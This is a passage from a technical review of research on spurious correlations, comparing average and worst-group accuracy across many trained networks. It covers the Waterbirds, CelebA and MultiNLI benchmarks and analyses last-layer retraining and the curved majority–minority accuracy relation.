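One test set can also contain both rising and falling trends. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) allow the linear relation to have a negative slope, then search shifted test sets for examples on which the slope is negative. On CivilComments, the two accuracies correlate positively across 710 text models on all 52,823 shifted comments, but on a subset of 25,000 the correlation is −0.3 or lower. The search used different models from the final test, so the pattern is not just a fit to particular models. But the search was designed to find negative correlations and did not use the identity groups, so it does not show that accuracy on any of those groups falls as the average rises.

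### Noisy labels and irrelevant features

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show how wrong labels in the training data can produce a falling trend. In their model, a few signal features are enough to classify every example correctly. The many remaining features, which they call nuisance features, are irrelevant to the label, and the shift changes only these. Their theorem applies to a linear classifier that uses m nuisance features and meets three conditions:

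1. The size of each weight on those features lies between a minimum w and a maximum W.
2. The average shift points against the weights. A positive number g measures how strongly: the weighted sum of the average shifts, divided by the total size of the weights, is −g or lower.
3. No example that the classifier labels positive has a score above m × w × g, so the shift can push all of them across the decision boundary.

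For any example that the classifier labels positive, the probability that the shift turns the prediction negative is then at least 1 − e^(−Γ), with

Γ = m × (wg − C/m)² / (2σ²W²)

where C is the highest score and σ limits the random spread of the shift in each feature. Suppose that all the weights are equal, g = 0.25, σ = 1 and C is half the maximum that the third condition allows. The bound is then 8% with 10 nuisance features, 54% with 100 and 90% with 300. A corollary relaxes the third condition, so that only some of the examples need to lie close to the boundary. The guaranteed error is then smaller in proportion.

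If some training labels are wrong, a classifier with zero training error has fit those too. The signal features predict the correct labels, so the classifier can memorize the wrong ones only by giving weight to nuisance features. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for the classifier that fits all the training labels with the smallest possible weights. More data can make the problem worse because, at a constant rate of label noise, it adds more wrong labels to memorize. In their simulation with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% of the labels flipped, larger training sets raised familiar accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy. Without label noise, larger training sets raised both.

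The second condition is the most demanding. In their simulation, Sanyal and colleagues set the shift after training, moving each nuisance feature against the sign of its learned weight. This is the adversarial shift that Miller and colleagues had warned about. As Sanyal and colleagues turned the shift away from this direction, the trend gradually changed from falling to rising. They argue that a shift is very unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to the weights and that a slight departure from perpendicular is enough. But by the theorem of Miller and colleagues, a random shift in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular. With equal weights and a random sign for the shift in each feature, g shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m. This cancels the factor m in Γ, so adding nuisance features no longer strengthens the bound. The shift therefore has to be aligned with the weights, which a spurious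 attribute can cause without an adversary.

Their experiments on images support this reading. One used satellite photographs of five kinds of land or building use, with training data in which the world region matched the label 90% of the time. The shifted test set did not have this built-in link. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned about 400 networks and found four patterns:

| Label noise | Link between region and label | All training labels fit | Trend across networks |
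|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | falling |
| no | yes | yes | rising |
| yes | yes | no | rising, but weaker |
| yes | no | yes | almost none |

In a second experiment, small networks classified handwritten digits whose color was linked to the label. The trend was upward at low levels of label noise and downward at higher levels.

These results apply only partly to worst-group accuracy. The theorem bounds the errors of one classifier and does not by itself give a trend across many. It also assumes nuisance features that are irrelevant to the label, whereas the background in Waterbirds predicts the label. The satellite test set removes the link between region and label, but a minority group would reverse it. Worst-group accuracy could therefore show a falling trend even though the satellite results without label noise show a rising one. The satellite experiment also added label noise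 with a probability of 0.5. That much noise is unlikely in Waterbirds, where the bird's species determines the label.

### Limits for deep networks

In all of these models, the features are given in advance and the classifier only weights them. A deep network learns its features, so its equivalents of t and s depend on training. None of the theorems predicts how architecture, pretraining or the learning rate will change them. A larger network might measure the bird and the background equally well, which would raise accuracy on every group. It might instead improve mostly at recognizing backgrounds, which would help the majority groups and could harm the minority groups. The two-feature example applies most directly to a network's final layer, which is a linear classifier on learned features, but those features need not be normally distributed or equally noisy.

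The example also treats both labels alike, which is unrealistic for CelebA, where blond hair is rare. A classifier can favor one label by adding a constant to its score. In the example with t = 30 degrees and s = 1, adding 0.5 toward one label raises accuracy on that label's minority group from 83.7% to 93.1% and lowers it on the other minority group to 68.5%. Worst-group accuracy falls by 15 points, although the classifier relies on the spurious feature as much as before. Average accuracy can rise even as worst-group accuracy falls if the favored label is more common.

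In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) simulated core and spurious features with normally distributed noise and obtained a curve like the one they had found for real networks. But once the simulated classifiers had finished training, their accuracy was close to 100% on both the majority and the minority group, while the curve remained on real images.

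## Scatter plots of many models, before and after retraining the last layer

Theory does not settle whether real networks differ mainly in how well they measure the relevant features or in how much they rely on the spurious one. To study this, Izmailov and colleagues trained dozens of networks on each dataset with the standard method and plotted worst-group accuracy against average accuracy, as Miller and colleagues had done for other shifts. They then refitted only the last layer of each network and plotted worst-group accuracy again. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the relation was uneven before refitting and nearly linear afterward.

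### Networks from standard training

Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on the FMoW satellite images and a set of chest X-rays. The networks include AlexNet, an early image network; several sizes of ResNet; ConvNext, a more recent design; and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Most started from weights pretrained on ImageNet or a larger version of it. The researchers used the same learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for all image networks. They note that these settings were poor for some of the vision transformers.

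For Waterbirds and CelebA, the horizontal axis shows training-weighted average accuracy. The axes are linear, not probit, so the slope is the number of points worst-group accuracy rises for each point of average accuracy. In the table, "after" means worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer.

| Dataset | Networks | Slope before | R-squared before | Slope after | R-squared after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
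| Waterbirds | 78 | 8.3 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 78 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| FMoW satellite images | 40 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 40 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Before retraining, all four trends are positive. On the two spurious-correlation benchmarks, very little of this is because the average includes the worst group. If both Waterbirds minority groups gain 8.3 points, the training-weighted average rises by 0.4 points, so the other 0.6 points must come from the majority groups. On CelebA, a gain of 3.9 points for blond men adds 0.03 points to the average. Networks that do better on the majority groups therefore tend to do better on the minority groups too.

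The fit is still much looser than the one Miller and colleagues found for CIFAR-10, where they conjectured errors of at most one point. If worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 points across the Waterbirds networks, an R-squared of 0.9 would leave a typical error of about 6 points around the line. Two networks with the same average accuracy can then easily differ by 12 points on the worst group, like the ResNet-50 models of Liu and colleagues and Sagawa and colleagues.

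Izmailov and colleagues also describe the Waterbirds and CelebA trends as not entirely linear. On Waterbirds, many networks have a worst-group accuracy of about 20%, and among these networks, worst-group accuracy is barely related to average accuracy. They mostly classify by the background when it conflicts with the bird, but their averages can still differ because the majority groups make up 95% of the average. The R-squared can still be 0.9 because the steep rise among the other networks accounts for most of the variation.

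On CelebA, higher average accuracy does not reliably go with higher worst-group accuracy among the best networks, whose worst-group accuracy lies between 40% and 50%. A ResNet-101 has the highest worst-group accuracy, 51%, with an average of 95.45%. The largest ConvNext has a higher average, 96.2%, but a lower worst-group accuracy.

This is weak evidence that the ResNet-101 is more robust. The test set has only 180 blond men, so accuracy on them has a standard error of 3.7 points, and the whole band from 40% to 50% is less than three standard errors wide. The top score among 78 networks is also probably partly due to luck. The difference in average accuracy is more reliable, because each network's average has a standard error of only about 0.14 points.

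The satellite trend is linear, in agreement with the earlier result of Miller and colleagues for the same world regions.

The X-ray trend is roughly linear. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious attribute is a chest drain, a tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Because 95% of the training images show no collapsed lung, Izmailov and colleagues measure AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The researchers calculate it separately for sick patients with and without a drain, and use the lower value in place of worst-group accuracy. They use the AUC for all sick patients together in place of average accuracy.

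That overall AUC is exactly the mean of the two separate values, weighted by the numbers of sick patients with and without a drain. In the validation data, 204 of the 504 sick patients have no drain. If the test data is similar, the lower value has a weight of at least 40% in the overall AUC, and this alone produces some correlation between them. The X-ray plot is therefore weaker evidence than its R-squared of 0.7 suggests.

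### Language models on MultiNLI

For text, Izmailov and colleagues compare four pretrained language models on MultiNLI: two sizes each of BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same general type. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Average | Worst group | Worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 82.3 | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| BERT-Large | 84.6 | 70.6 | 76.6 |
| DeBERTa-Base | 88.9 | 80.4 | 82.3 |
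| DeBERTa-Large | 90.2 | 81.2 | 84.8 |

The four models rank in the same order in every column. A line through the four points has a slope of about 2.0 before retraining and 1.4 after. Four models are too few to test whether the relation is linear, but the paper also reports seven more versions of BERT-Base with different pretraining or weight decay. The model with the higher average accuracy has the lower worst-group accuracy in only one of the 55 pairs among these eleven models.

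Some of the seven additional versions are deliberately poor, with random starting weights or very strong weight decay, so the comparison spans average accuracies from 46.4% to 90.2%. Over that range, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI clearly rises with average accuracy. The two DeBERTa models differ by 0.8 points in worst-group accuracy, which is within sampling error.

### How last-layer retraining works

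A network's worst-group accuracy depends both on the features it calculates and on the weights its last layer gives them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced a way to change the weights without changing the features. They call it deep feature reweighting, or DFR. The main version has five steps:

1. Train a network on the full training set with the standard method. This step needs no group labels.
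2. Discard the last layer. The rest of the network turns each image or text into a list of numbers, its features.
3. Take validation data with group labels, keep every example from the smallest group, and draw an equal number at random from each other group. Waterbirds has 133 validation images in each of its two smallest groups, which gives a balanced set of 532.
4. Fit a new last layer to the features of this balanced set by logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a linear classifier. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets many of them to exactly zero, which helps because the features outnumber the examples.
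5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random balanced sets and average the resulting weights.

The only setting to choose is the penalty strength. Kirichenko and colleagues choose it by fitting on half of the validation data and testing on the other half, then refit on all the validation data.

In the balanced set, the background no longer predicts the bird, so relying on the background alone does not help the new layer. The following table gives the results in percent, with averages weighted by each group's share of the training data. The CivilComments scores use the 16 overlapping groups.

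| Benchmark | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

On every benchmark, retraining the last layer raises worst-group accuracy and lowers average accuracy. Retraining does not change the features, so the classifiers before and after differ only in how they use them. In the two-feature model, this corresponds to turning the classifier from 30 degrees toward 0.

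Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Waterbirds networks on birds against a plain grey background. A ResNet-50 trained on the usual data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. When they removed all minority-group images from the training data, worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4% on the original images but was still 94% on the grey ones. A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. The networks trained on the original backgrounds could therefore recognize the birds almost as well as the one trained on grey backgrounds, but a misleading background often changed their predictions.

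The same paper shows a limit of last-layer retraining in an experiment where each image had an easy digit in its top half and a harder object in its bottom half, and only the bottom half defined the label. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Retraining the last layer still recovered high accuracy when the harder object was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck. When the digit matched in 95% or 99% of the images, retraining came close to the best achievable accuracy for all three kinds of object. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang start a theoretical study from the finding that networks still learn core features.

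### The plots after retraining

After last-layer retraining, R-squared rounds to 1.0 in the Waterbirds and CelebA plots. The flat stretch near 20% disappears from the Waterbirds plot, and on CelebA the networks with the best average accuracy now also have the best worst-group accuracy. A large ConvNext reaches a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. On the satellite data, the trend is still upward, but R-squared falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Retraining there also adapts the network to more recent images, because the validation data is newer than the training data.

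The X-ray data is the exception, with an R-squared of only 0.2. It contains no known images of healthy patients with a drain, so Izmailov and colleagues could not build a balanced set and retrained on all the validation data instead. Relying on the drain also does not necessarily harm any group. Retraining therefore does not serve the same purpose here as on Waterbirds.

Izmailov and colleagues conclude that networks with better average accuracy generally learn better representations of the core features. In the two-feature model, retraining the last layer gives all the networks similar, small angles, so they differ mainly in noise, and their worst-group accuracy follows their average accuracy. Before retraining, the networks also differ in angle, which scatters the points. Average accuracy therefore tracks the quality of a network's features more closely than how well its last layer uses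 them.

A comparison of training methods supports this account. On Waterbirds, standard training gave 68.8% on the worst group and group DRO gave 90.6%. After retraining, the figures were 91.1% and 90%. The results on the other benchmarks are similar, with CivilComments in its four-group version:

| Benchmark | Standard training | Group DRO | Standard training, retrained | Group DRO, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
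| CelebA | 44.0 | 90.6 | 89.4 | 91.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 73.3 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 80.4 | 78.8 | 77.3 |

Group DRO had the advantage of a search over settings and of stopping when worst-group accuracy on the validation data was highest. Even so, its lead of 6 to 47 points shrank to less than 2 points or disappeared after retraining. Retraining also did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal. Most of group DRO's benefit on these benchmarks therefore seems to come from using the features better.

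In the plots after retraining, the horizontal axis still shows the original network's average accuracy, while the vertical axis shows the retrained network's worst-group accuracy. The straight lines show that the first predicts the second. This is a narrower result than accuracy on the line, because the plots don't show whether the retrained networks' own average and worst-group accuracies are linearly related.

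Average accuracy can identify a good network to retrain without group labels, but retraining the last layer requires a balanced set, and building one usually takes group labels. Without retraining, average accuracy is more loosely related to worst-group accuracy, as in the first set of plots.

### What retraining leaves behind

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) argues that a retrained network can still depend on the shortcut. Le and colleagues repeated the procedure on Waterbirds and on photographs of skin lesions, which the network classifies as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the benign images show a colored patch on the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. Le and colleagues therefore pasted patches onto some malignant validation and test images to test that combination.

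Retraining set 65% of the last-layer weights to zero on Waterbirds and 96% on the skin images. Le and colleagues then used activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a feature or prediction. Some features responded only to the lesion and some mainly to the patch or other irrelevant areas. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. A new last layer can drop a feature that responds only to patches, but it cannot separate the two signals in a mixed feature, so it must keep or drop them together.

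The activation maps are only suggestive because they come from a few example images, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate. Their group accuracies on Waterbirds provide more direct evidence. Before retraining, a matching background raised accuracy by 13.1 points for landbirds and 23.7 points for waterbirds. Retraining removed most of this effect, reducing the gains to 4.2 and 2.5 points.

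The skin results are harder to interpret. After retraining, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Le and colleagues use "worst group" to mean the group that was worst before retraining. By the usual definition, worst-group accuracy rose only to 77.7%. The pasted patches also did not work as a cue for benign lesions. Before retraining, accuracy on malignant lesions was about 65% with or without a patch, and afterward it was 98.6% with one. The network may have learned to recognize the pasting itself, since the retraining data included pasted patches only on malignant lesions.

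Yang and colleagues raise a different objection, that features from standard training are good enough only for some kinds of shift. They tested balancing the data separately for learning the features and for fitting the last layer. On datasets they class as spurious correlation, balancing helped the last layer but not the features. On those they class as attribute imbalance, which include MultiNLI, balancing helped the features slightly and the last layer not at all.

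Part of the disagreement may come from the use of group labels. Yang and colleagues use none in their main comparison, so their last-layer retraining balances only the classes. Its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 63.8%, compared with 66.4% for standard training. The three MultiNLI classes are already equally common, so balancing them doesn't reduce the correlation between negation words and class. Izmailov and colleagues balanced the groups and gained 5 points. On Waterbirds, the class-balanced version still reached 89.0%, because the validation set already splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds.

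### Group-balanced accuracy and precision

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets, including the four benchmarks. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method and compared worst-group accuracy with several other measures. Worst-group accuracy rose roughly linearly with the group-balanced average and with a label-balanced average, which gives each label equal weight. They don't report a consistent positive correlation between worst-group accuracy and plain average accuracy.

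The worst group's large share of the group-balanced average already favors a rising trend, and the range of methods adds to this effect. Many of the 20 methods aim to raise accuracy on small groups, often at some cost to large ones, and equal weights count such an exchange as a gain. The Waterbirds results of Le and colleagues show how much this matters. Weighting their group accuracies in three ways gives the following percentages:

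| Measure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 72.9 | 91.3 |
| Group-balanced average | 88.9 | 93.6 |
| Test-set average | 91.2 | 93.5 |
| Training-weighted average | 98.1 | 95.3 |

A plot of these two classifiers would slope upward with either of the first two averages and downward with the training-weighted one. The accuracy-on-the-line claim for Waterbirds requires the training-weighted average, so the upward trend that Yang and colleagues report does not support it.

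They also found that worst-group accuracy falls as worst-case precision rises. A model's precision for a label is the share of its predictions of that label that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest value for any label. An invented example based on CelebA shows why the two can conflict. Suppose 150 of 1,000 people are blond, and a model correctly labels 80% of them and 98% of the others. It labels 120 blond people and 17 others as blond, so its precision for "blond" is 88%. A second model correctly labels 92% of both. It labels 138 blond people and 68 others as blond, so its precision for "blond" is 67%.

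The second model is better for rare blond men if the gain extends to them, but a third of its "blond" predictions are wrong. This conflict can arise without a spurious attribute, whenever one label is rare and a model starts predicting it more often. The negative trend in precision is therefore poor evidence about reliance on shortcuts, though it matters in uses such as medical diagnosis, where false alarms are harmful.

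Worst-group accuracy is negatively correlated with calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Lower calibration error is better, so taken at face value, the correlation means that models with higher worst-group accuracy are also better calibrated, which is not a trade-off. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe calibration error as a second measure that conflicts with worst-group accuracy because the correlation is negative.

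### How the choice of models shapes the trend

Researchers choose which models to include in a scatter plot, and there is no natural population of models to sample at random. Izmailov and colleagues varied the architecture and pretraining but kept the training settings fixed. This emphasizes differences in feature quality, which tend to move both accuracies in the same direction. Yang and colleagues mostly used one architecture for each kind of data and varied the method and settings, which can change how a model uses its features.

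Izmailov and colleagues held some settings constant in the plots that can affect worst-group accuracy. In a separate test on CelebA with a ResNet-50, training without weight decay gave worst-group accuracy about 5 points lower than the best weight decay value did, but the highest after retraining the last layer. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues found that high learning rates make networks more robust to spurious correlations (*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, 2025). Plots that included many learning rates and weight decays for each architecture would probably show more vertical scatter.

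The 78 networks also provide less information than 78 independent ones would, because related networks are likely to make similar errors. ConvNext alone appears in several sizes and with two pretraining datasets. Very weak networks such as AlexNet raise R-squared by widening the range of accuracies, but this does not help anyone choose between two strong networks. A different collection of models can also change the shape of the trend. Liang and colleagues plotted 500 models and found a curve instead of a line.

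## The curved relation between majority and minority accuracy

For *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang and colleagues trained 500 models on each of six image datasets and compared accuracy on a majority part of the data with accuracy on a minority part. On the three datasets with a spurious correlation, minority accuracy fell as majority accuracy rose, up to a turning point after which both rose together. Plotted against each other, the two accuracies form a crescent, which Liang and colleagues call the "moon shape". Choosing the model with the higher majority accuracy therefore tends to give higher minority accuracy only among models past the turning point.

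### Models and datasets

The 500 models cover every combination of five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. The architectures are three sizes of ResNet and two of MobileNet, a family of small networks designed for phones. Learning rates ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01, batch sizes from 8 to 128 images, and training lengths from 1 to 25 epochs, or passes through the training set. All the networks started from ImageNet weights. Liang and colleagues took the ranges from AutoGluon, a tool that searches automatically for a good model, so the collection includes many settings that such a search would try and then reject.

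| Dataset | Task | Majority part | Minority part | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | cat or dog | indoors | outdoors | 88% of cats indoors, 88% of dogs outdoors |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water background | land background | 80% of waterbirds on water, 80% of landbirds on land |
| Modified CIFAR-4, version 1 | moves by air or by land | vehicles | animals | 90% of air images are airplanes, 90% of land images are horses |
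| PACS | 7 classes | photos | cartoons | 1,200 photos, 600 cartoons |
| OfficeHome | 65 classes | product pictures | clip art | 3,965 product pictures, 800 clip art |
| Modified CIFAR-4, version 2 | moves by air or by land | vehicles | animals | 4,500 vehicles, 500 animals |

The first three datasets have a spurious correlation. In the last three, one kind of image is rare, but the datasets were not designed to link that kind to the label.

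Each of the two parts, which Liang and colleagues call subpopulations, contains all images with one value of the attribute, whatever their label. The minority subpopulation of Waterbirds is every bird on land, including both waterbirds, whose background is misleading, and landbirds, whose background helps. The subpopulations therefore differ from the majority and minority groups of the usual Waterbirds analysis.

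Minority accuracy is a poor stand-in for worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues' standard-training model is 24 to 26 points less accurate on birds with a misleading background than on the same kind of bird with a matching one. Yet if both labels were equally common on each background, its accuracy would be 84.8% on water and 86.0% on land. With labels balanced this way, a classifier that used only the background would also score the same on both. The curve describes how accuracy in one setting changes with accuracy in another, so a model can rely heavily on the background without showing a gap between the two settings.

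### From the two subpopulations to the usual plot

Liang and colleagues derive the usual plot of shifted against familiar accuracy from the subpopulation accuracies. If M is majority accuracy and m is minority accuracy, then

familiar accuracy = 0.9 × M + 0.1 × m

shifted accuracy = 0.5 × M + 0.5 × m

The weights 0.9 and 0.1 fit version 2 of Modified CIFAR-4 exactly but are only an example for the other datasets. On Waterbirds, if 80% of waterbirds and 20% of landbirds have a water background, then at most 80% of all training images can have one.

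Eliminating M from the two equations gives

shifted accuracy = 0.56 × familiar accuracy + 0.44 × m

Even if minority accuracy were the same for every model, shifted accuracy would rise by 0.56 points for each point of familiar accuracy, because both contain majority accuracy. The usual plot therefore hides part of the trade-off:

| Change in minority accuracy per point of majority accuracy | Change in shifted accuracy per point of familiar accuracy |
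|---|---|
| +3 | +1.67 |
| +1 | +1.00 |
| 0 | +0.56 |
| −0.5 | +0.29 |
| −1 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.71 |

With these weights, the usual plot slopes downward only where minority accuracy falls by more than one point for each point gained in majority accuracy, and a smaller loss appears as a shallow rise. This helps explain why Liang and colleagues found the curvature on the three rare-subpopulation datasets subtle in the usual plot but clear once they separated the subpopulations.

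### Why the space above the curve is empty

A model that does better on the majority subpopulation need not do worse on the minority one. Liang and colleagues show this with a thought experiment in which two trained models, A and B, are mixed by using A with probability p for each image and B otherwise. The mixture's accuracy on any set of images is p times A's accuracy plus (1 − p) times B's, so on a plot of minority against majority accuracy, varying p traces the straight line between the two models.

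Suppose that three models with invented accuracies lie on a curve. The first has 75% majority accuracy and 60% minority accuracy, the second has 85% and 50%, and the third has 95% and 70%. Choosing between the first and third models by a fair coin flip gives 85% and 65%, which matches the second model on the majority subpopulation and beats it by 15 points on the minority one. Classifiers above the curve are therefore easy to construct. The 500 trained models stay close to the curve because of how training with these settings turns out, although other classifiers can do better.

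### Ordinary and probit axes

Some of the curvature comes from the choice of axes. Suppose that minority accuracy is always 0.5 below majority accuracy on the probit scale, which gives a straight line on probit axes. Majority accuracies of 60%, 80% and 95% then correspond to minority accuracies of 40%, 63% and 87%. Minority accuracy rises by 1.2 points per point of majority accuracy over the first interval and by 1.6 over the second, so the same line bends upward on percentage axes.

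Liang and colleagues redrew all six plots on the probit scale. The plots for the three datasets with rare subpopulations became linear, in agreement with Miller and colleagues, while those for the three with a spurious correlation stayed curved. R-squared for a straight-line fit differed markedly between the two groups.

The falling stretch is more informative than R-squared, because a weak fit might reflect only a poor choice of scale. The probit scale can straighten a rising curve, but neither it nor any other scale that preserves the order of accuracies can turn a fall into a rise.

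### Varying only the correlation

The six datasets differ in much more than whether they have a spurious correlation, so Liang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on version 1 of Modified CIFAR-4. The label is whether the object moves by air or land, and the attribute is whether it is a vehicle or an animal. They used four training sets of 10,000 images, each with 5,000 images per label, 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. Only the link between label and attribute differed between the sets, and the test data stayed the same.

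With these totals fixed, the number of airplanes determines the rest. A set with 3,000 airplanes has 3,000 cars, 2,000 birds and 2,000 horses, so vehicles make up 60% of each label and there is no correlation. A set with 4,500 airplanes has 1,500 cars, 500 birds and 3,500 horses, so vehicles make up 90% of the air images but 30% of the land images.

The curve bent more as the correlation grew stronger. The size of the minority subpopulation and the balance of the labels stayed constant, so they cannot explain this. This is the paper's best evidence that the correlation causes the curvature, and it does not depend on comparing dissimilar datasets.

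However, the experiment cannot separate two effects of the correlation. In the example above, raising the number of airplanes from 3,000 to 4,500 makes being an animal a sign of moving by land, but it also cuts the number of birds from 2,000 to 500. A network might do badly on birds because it has learned the shortcut or because it has seen few birds. Because the totals are fixed, the correlation cannot change without changing the number of birds. Separating the two effects would require training sets of different sizes, for example with the number of birds held at 500 while the other groups vary.

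Their simulation trained logistic regression on 3,000 artificial examples. The curvature grew when they raised the majority share from 50% to 90%, and when they raised the number of spurious features from 10 to 50 alongside 100 core features. In the simulation, the majority group contains the examples whose attribute matches the label, as in the usual Waterbirds analysis, so majority and minority accuracy measure different things there than in the image experiments.

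### Robustness checks and the choice of settings

Liang and colleagues plotted the models separately for each number of epochs to test whether the curve simply reflected networks at different stages of training. The curve appeared in every plot, including those for 10 and 25 epochs, by which time most models had converged.

But models trained for the same number of epochs can be at very different stages of training. The learning rates differ by a factor of 100, and a batch size of 8 gives 16 times as many updates per epoch as a batch size of 128. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates roughly measures how far training has moved a network. By this measure, the models within one plot differ by a factor of up to 1,600, and the slowest settings move a network only 1/64 as far in 25 epochs as the fastest settings do in one. Some of the networks trained for 25 epochs may therefore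 have barely adapted to the task. A stricter test would compare models with the same training loss.

The curve also appeared in networks trained from scratch on Modified CIFAR-4, so ImageNet pretraining is not necessary for it. On PACS, plotting accuracy on three equally large subpopulations (photos, cartoons and sketches) gave a curved surface, so Liang and colleagues conclude that unequal group sizes are not necessary either. The PACS result is weak evidence about spurious correlation, because PACS has none by design and its curve for two subpopulations became straight on the probit scale.

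On MetaShift, the curve held for three training methods other than standard training: group DRO, invariant risk minimization and VREx. Invariant risk minimization tries to learn features on which the same final classifier works best in every part of the training data, while VREx penalizes differences in loss between those parts. The group DRO result is surprising because the method can sharply raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at almost the same average. The choice of groups may explain the difference. Liang and colleagues used the group DRO code from DomainBed, a benchmark suite that normally treats each whole domain as one group. If the groups were "indoors" and "outdoors", the method was given no direct information about which images had a misleading background.

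All 500 models used the same optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes of the network's weights. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) compared five optimizers on shifted data. Those that use one step size for all weights, such as the one Liang and colleagues used, did better in most of the 12 tasks than those that adapt the step size for each weight. They did better on PACS and OfficeHome, for example, where the test images were in a style absent from training, which is a harder test than a style that is rare in training. Still, the result suggests that models trained with several optimizers might spread out around the curve or form more than one curve.

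### The theory and what it leaves out

An appendix to the paper gives a theorem about the gap between majority and minority accuracy for two labels. In its simplest form, the theorem is

accuracy gap = |a − b| × |accuracy on label 1 − accuracy on label 0|

Here a and b are the shares of label 1 in the majority and minority subpopulations. With 4,500 airplanes in the controlled experiment, 75% of the vehicles and 12.5% of the animals move by air, so the first factor, a − b, is 0.625. A classifier that is right on 95% of air images and 85% of land images has a gap of 6.25 points. Without a correlation, a equals b and the gap is zero.

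The theorem assumes that, once the label is known, the attribute has no effect on the image, so a cat would look the same to the classifier indoors and outdoors. A visible background violates this assumption. Under the theorem, a classifier would be equally accurate on waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, but the model of Liu and colleagues has a gap of 24 points between them. The theorem's accuracy gap comes from a classifier that favors one label combined with subpopulations that contain the labels in different proportions, not from a shortcut.

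The theorem also does not explain the controlled experiment. Its factor |a − b| refers to the evaluation data, which Liang and colleagues kept fixed while they changed the training set. The growing curvature must therefore come from changes in the trained networks, which the theorem does not describe.

To explain the curve itself, the appendix suggests that different models may behave like one classifier with different cutoffs. Moving the cutoff raises accuracy on one label and lowers it on the other along a curve, known as the ROC curve, so the accuracy gap changes nonlinearly. But this seems to bend the plot the wrong way. Suppose that 88% of indoor images show cats and 88% of outdoor images show dogs, and that the classifier's scores for the two animals are normally distributed and two standard deviations apart. The results are as follows:

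| Cutoff | Accuracy on cats | Accuracy on dogs | Indoor accuracy | Outdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| favors "dog" | 69.1% | 93.3% | 72.0% | 90.4% |
| neutral | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| favors "cat" | 93.3% | 69.1% | 90.4% | 72.0% |

A coin flip between the two biased cutoffs gives 81.2% accuracy on both subpopulations, which is worse than the neutral cutoff. The trained models show the opposite pattern, since mixtures of them beat the models in between. A shifting cutoff can contribute to the scatter but does not produce a curve that falls and then rises. In the two-feature model, such a curve could arise if the weaker networks differ mainly in how much they rely on the background and the stronger ones mainly in noise.

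### Waterbirds in other collections of models

On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues' plot is flat among weak networks, while Liang and colleagues' curve falls there. Both rise among strong networks.

The strength of the correlation does not explain the disagreement. Liang and colleagues use a version of Waterbirds with a weaker correlation (80%) than the standard one (95%), and their own controlled experiment implies that the standard version should show the stronger curve. The horizontal axes also differ, but this should not hide a curve, because the majority groups make up 95% of the average that Izmailov and colleagues use. If minority accuracy fell by five points for each point gained on the majority groups, that average would still rise by 0.7 points, and the fall would be visible.

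This leaves the vertical axis and the choice of models as the likelier explanations. Izmailov and colleagues measure accuracy on the worst of four groups, while Liang and colleagues measure it on all birds on land. Izmailov and colleagues also used one learning rate for all their networks, whereas Liang and colleagues included settings under which a network may barely train. If those barely trained networks form the falling stretch of the curve, that stretch matters for an automated search that has to compare them, but much less for someone choosing between well-trained networks.

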